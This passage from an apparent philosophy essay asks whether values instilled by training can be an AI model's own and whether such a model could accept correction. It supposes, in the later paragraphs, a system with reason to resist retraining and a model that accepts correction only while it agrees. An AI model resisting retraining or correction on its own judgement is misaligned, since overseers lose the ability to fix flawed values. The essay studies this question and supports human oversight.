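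Mythos Preview correctly pointed out the problem, but this doesn't help much, because a model can learn to do that in the same way that it learns to endorse the document. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 endorsed the document less often, but this may mean only that they tend to hedge more.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that training may give models mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models knowing. It also warns that Claude may convince itself, through a series of plausible steps, that some unusual action is justified. If a model can have flawed values without knowing it, its sincere approval of its values can't rule out that they are flawed. Anthropic concludes that people need to keep enough oversight to find and correct such errors, and asks Claude to support this.

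People are in a somewhat similar position. The woman who approves of being subordinate to men learned that approval together with the belief it supports. But her upbringing also gave her stories, friends and experiences that nobody selected to make her approve, and some of these might lead her to change her mind. A developer is more like the rulers in *Brave New World*, because it can select training examples that produce approval and continue until nearly every answer is yes.

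This argument is about whether the values are good and doesn't settle whether they are the model's own. If a model really had second-order volitions and was satisfied with them, Frankfurt would have to say it identified with its values, however its developers had produced them. Philosophers who think history matters would ask whether the training left the model able to revise its values for good reasons. Smith's two versions of JoJo suggest a way to test this. Researchers could give a model good arguments against something it endorses, along with bad but equally persuasive ones, and see whether only the good ones change its mind and its conduct. Passing would be better evidence than 25 "yes" answers, provided the researchers hadn't trained the model on the same arguments.

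### Standards that someone can rewrite

Velleman argued that an agent can't disown its governing motive, because it would have to rely on that motive to reject it. He was thinking of people, whose standards nobody can replace overnight, but developers can do something close to that with a language model. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed 176 patterns in Haiku 4.5, it kept writing progress reports, but by a lower standard of honesty. The rest of this discussion extends Velleman's argument to such cases, which he didn't consider.

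If developers rewrite a system's standards while it isn't running, the system hasn't disowned its old standards, just as a man whose character changes after a stroke hasn't disowned his old character. Velleman's argument was about rejecting a motive, not losing one, so this case doesn't undermine it.

The case is different if the system itself asks for the change. Suppose a system judges every option by whether it keeps the system's promises. It works out that it would keep more of them if it cared about people's welfare instead, and asks its developers to retrain it accordingly. Until they do, it relies on its old standard, as Velleman says. Afterwards it can judge by its new standard that caring only about promises was foolish. It has then completely disowned the old standard, and it always had some standard to judge by. The argument shows that an agent always relies on some standard when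 it assesses itself, but not that it always relies on the same one.

Velleman could reply that promises and welfare are only two views about what counts as a reason, and that the system wanted to act in accordance with reasons throughout. That may be true, but a desire to act for some reason or other was not specific enough to settle whether the woman outside the bar should smoke. A person's more definite standards may seem inescapable because they change slowly and she can't choose to replace them. If developers can retrain a system in an afternoon, its standards don't even seem inescapable.

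Developers can give two copies of a model different standards, have the second grade the first one's answers, and use the grades to determine what the next version will value. Neither copy can judge without using its own standard, but each can reject the other's. Anthropic already does something a little like this when it uses Claude to rank responses for later training. The next version's values have then been endorsed, but by a different system. The whole series of versions, if we count it as one agent, can reject any of its standards by having another version do it, but no single version has chosen the standards it starts with.

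This affects whether a system governed by its own assessments could accept correction. Parfit's young nobleman feared losing his ideals, so he arranged for his wife to hold him to them. A system that cared only about acting on its present standards would have a similar reason to resist retraining. But a system that wanted to act on good reasons, and knew it might be wrong about which reasons are good, could see retraining as a way to find its mistakes. Someone who knows she has been drinking may give a friend her car keys even though she feels fine, but she is right to do so only if the friend is sober. Similarly, the system would need grounds for thinking its developers can see its errors better than it can.

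Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate attempts to adjust, retrain or shut it down, and also hopes that Claude will agree with the reasons for this. *Claude's Constitution* reports that when Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were asked which part of the constitution was weakest, they most often chose this combination because they thought it unstable. These answers also come from training, but the difficulty they describe is real. A model that accepts correction only while it agrees with the reasons could stop accepting it because of a flaw in its judgement, just when correction was most needed. But if it accepts correction whatever it thinks of the reasons, its own assessment doesn't govern what it does on this point.
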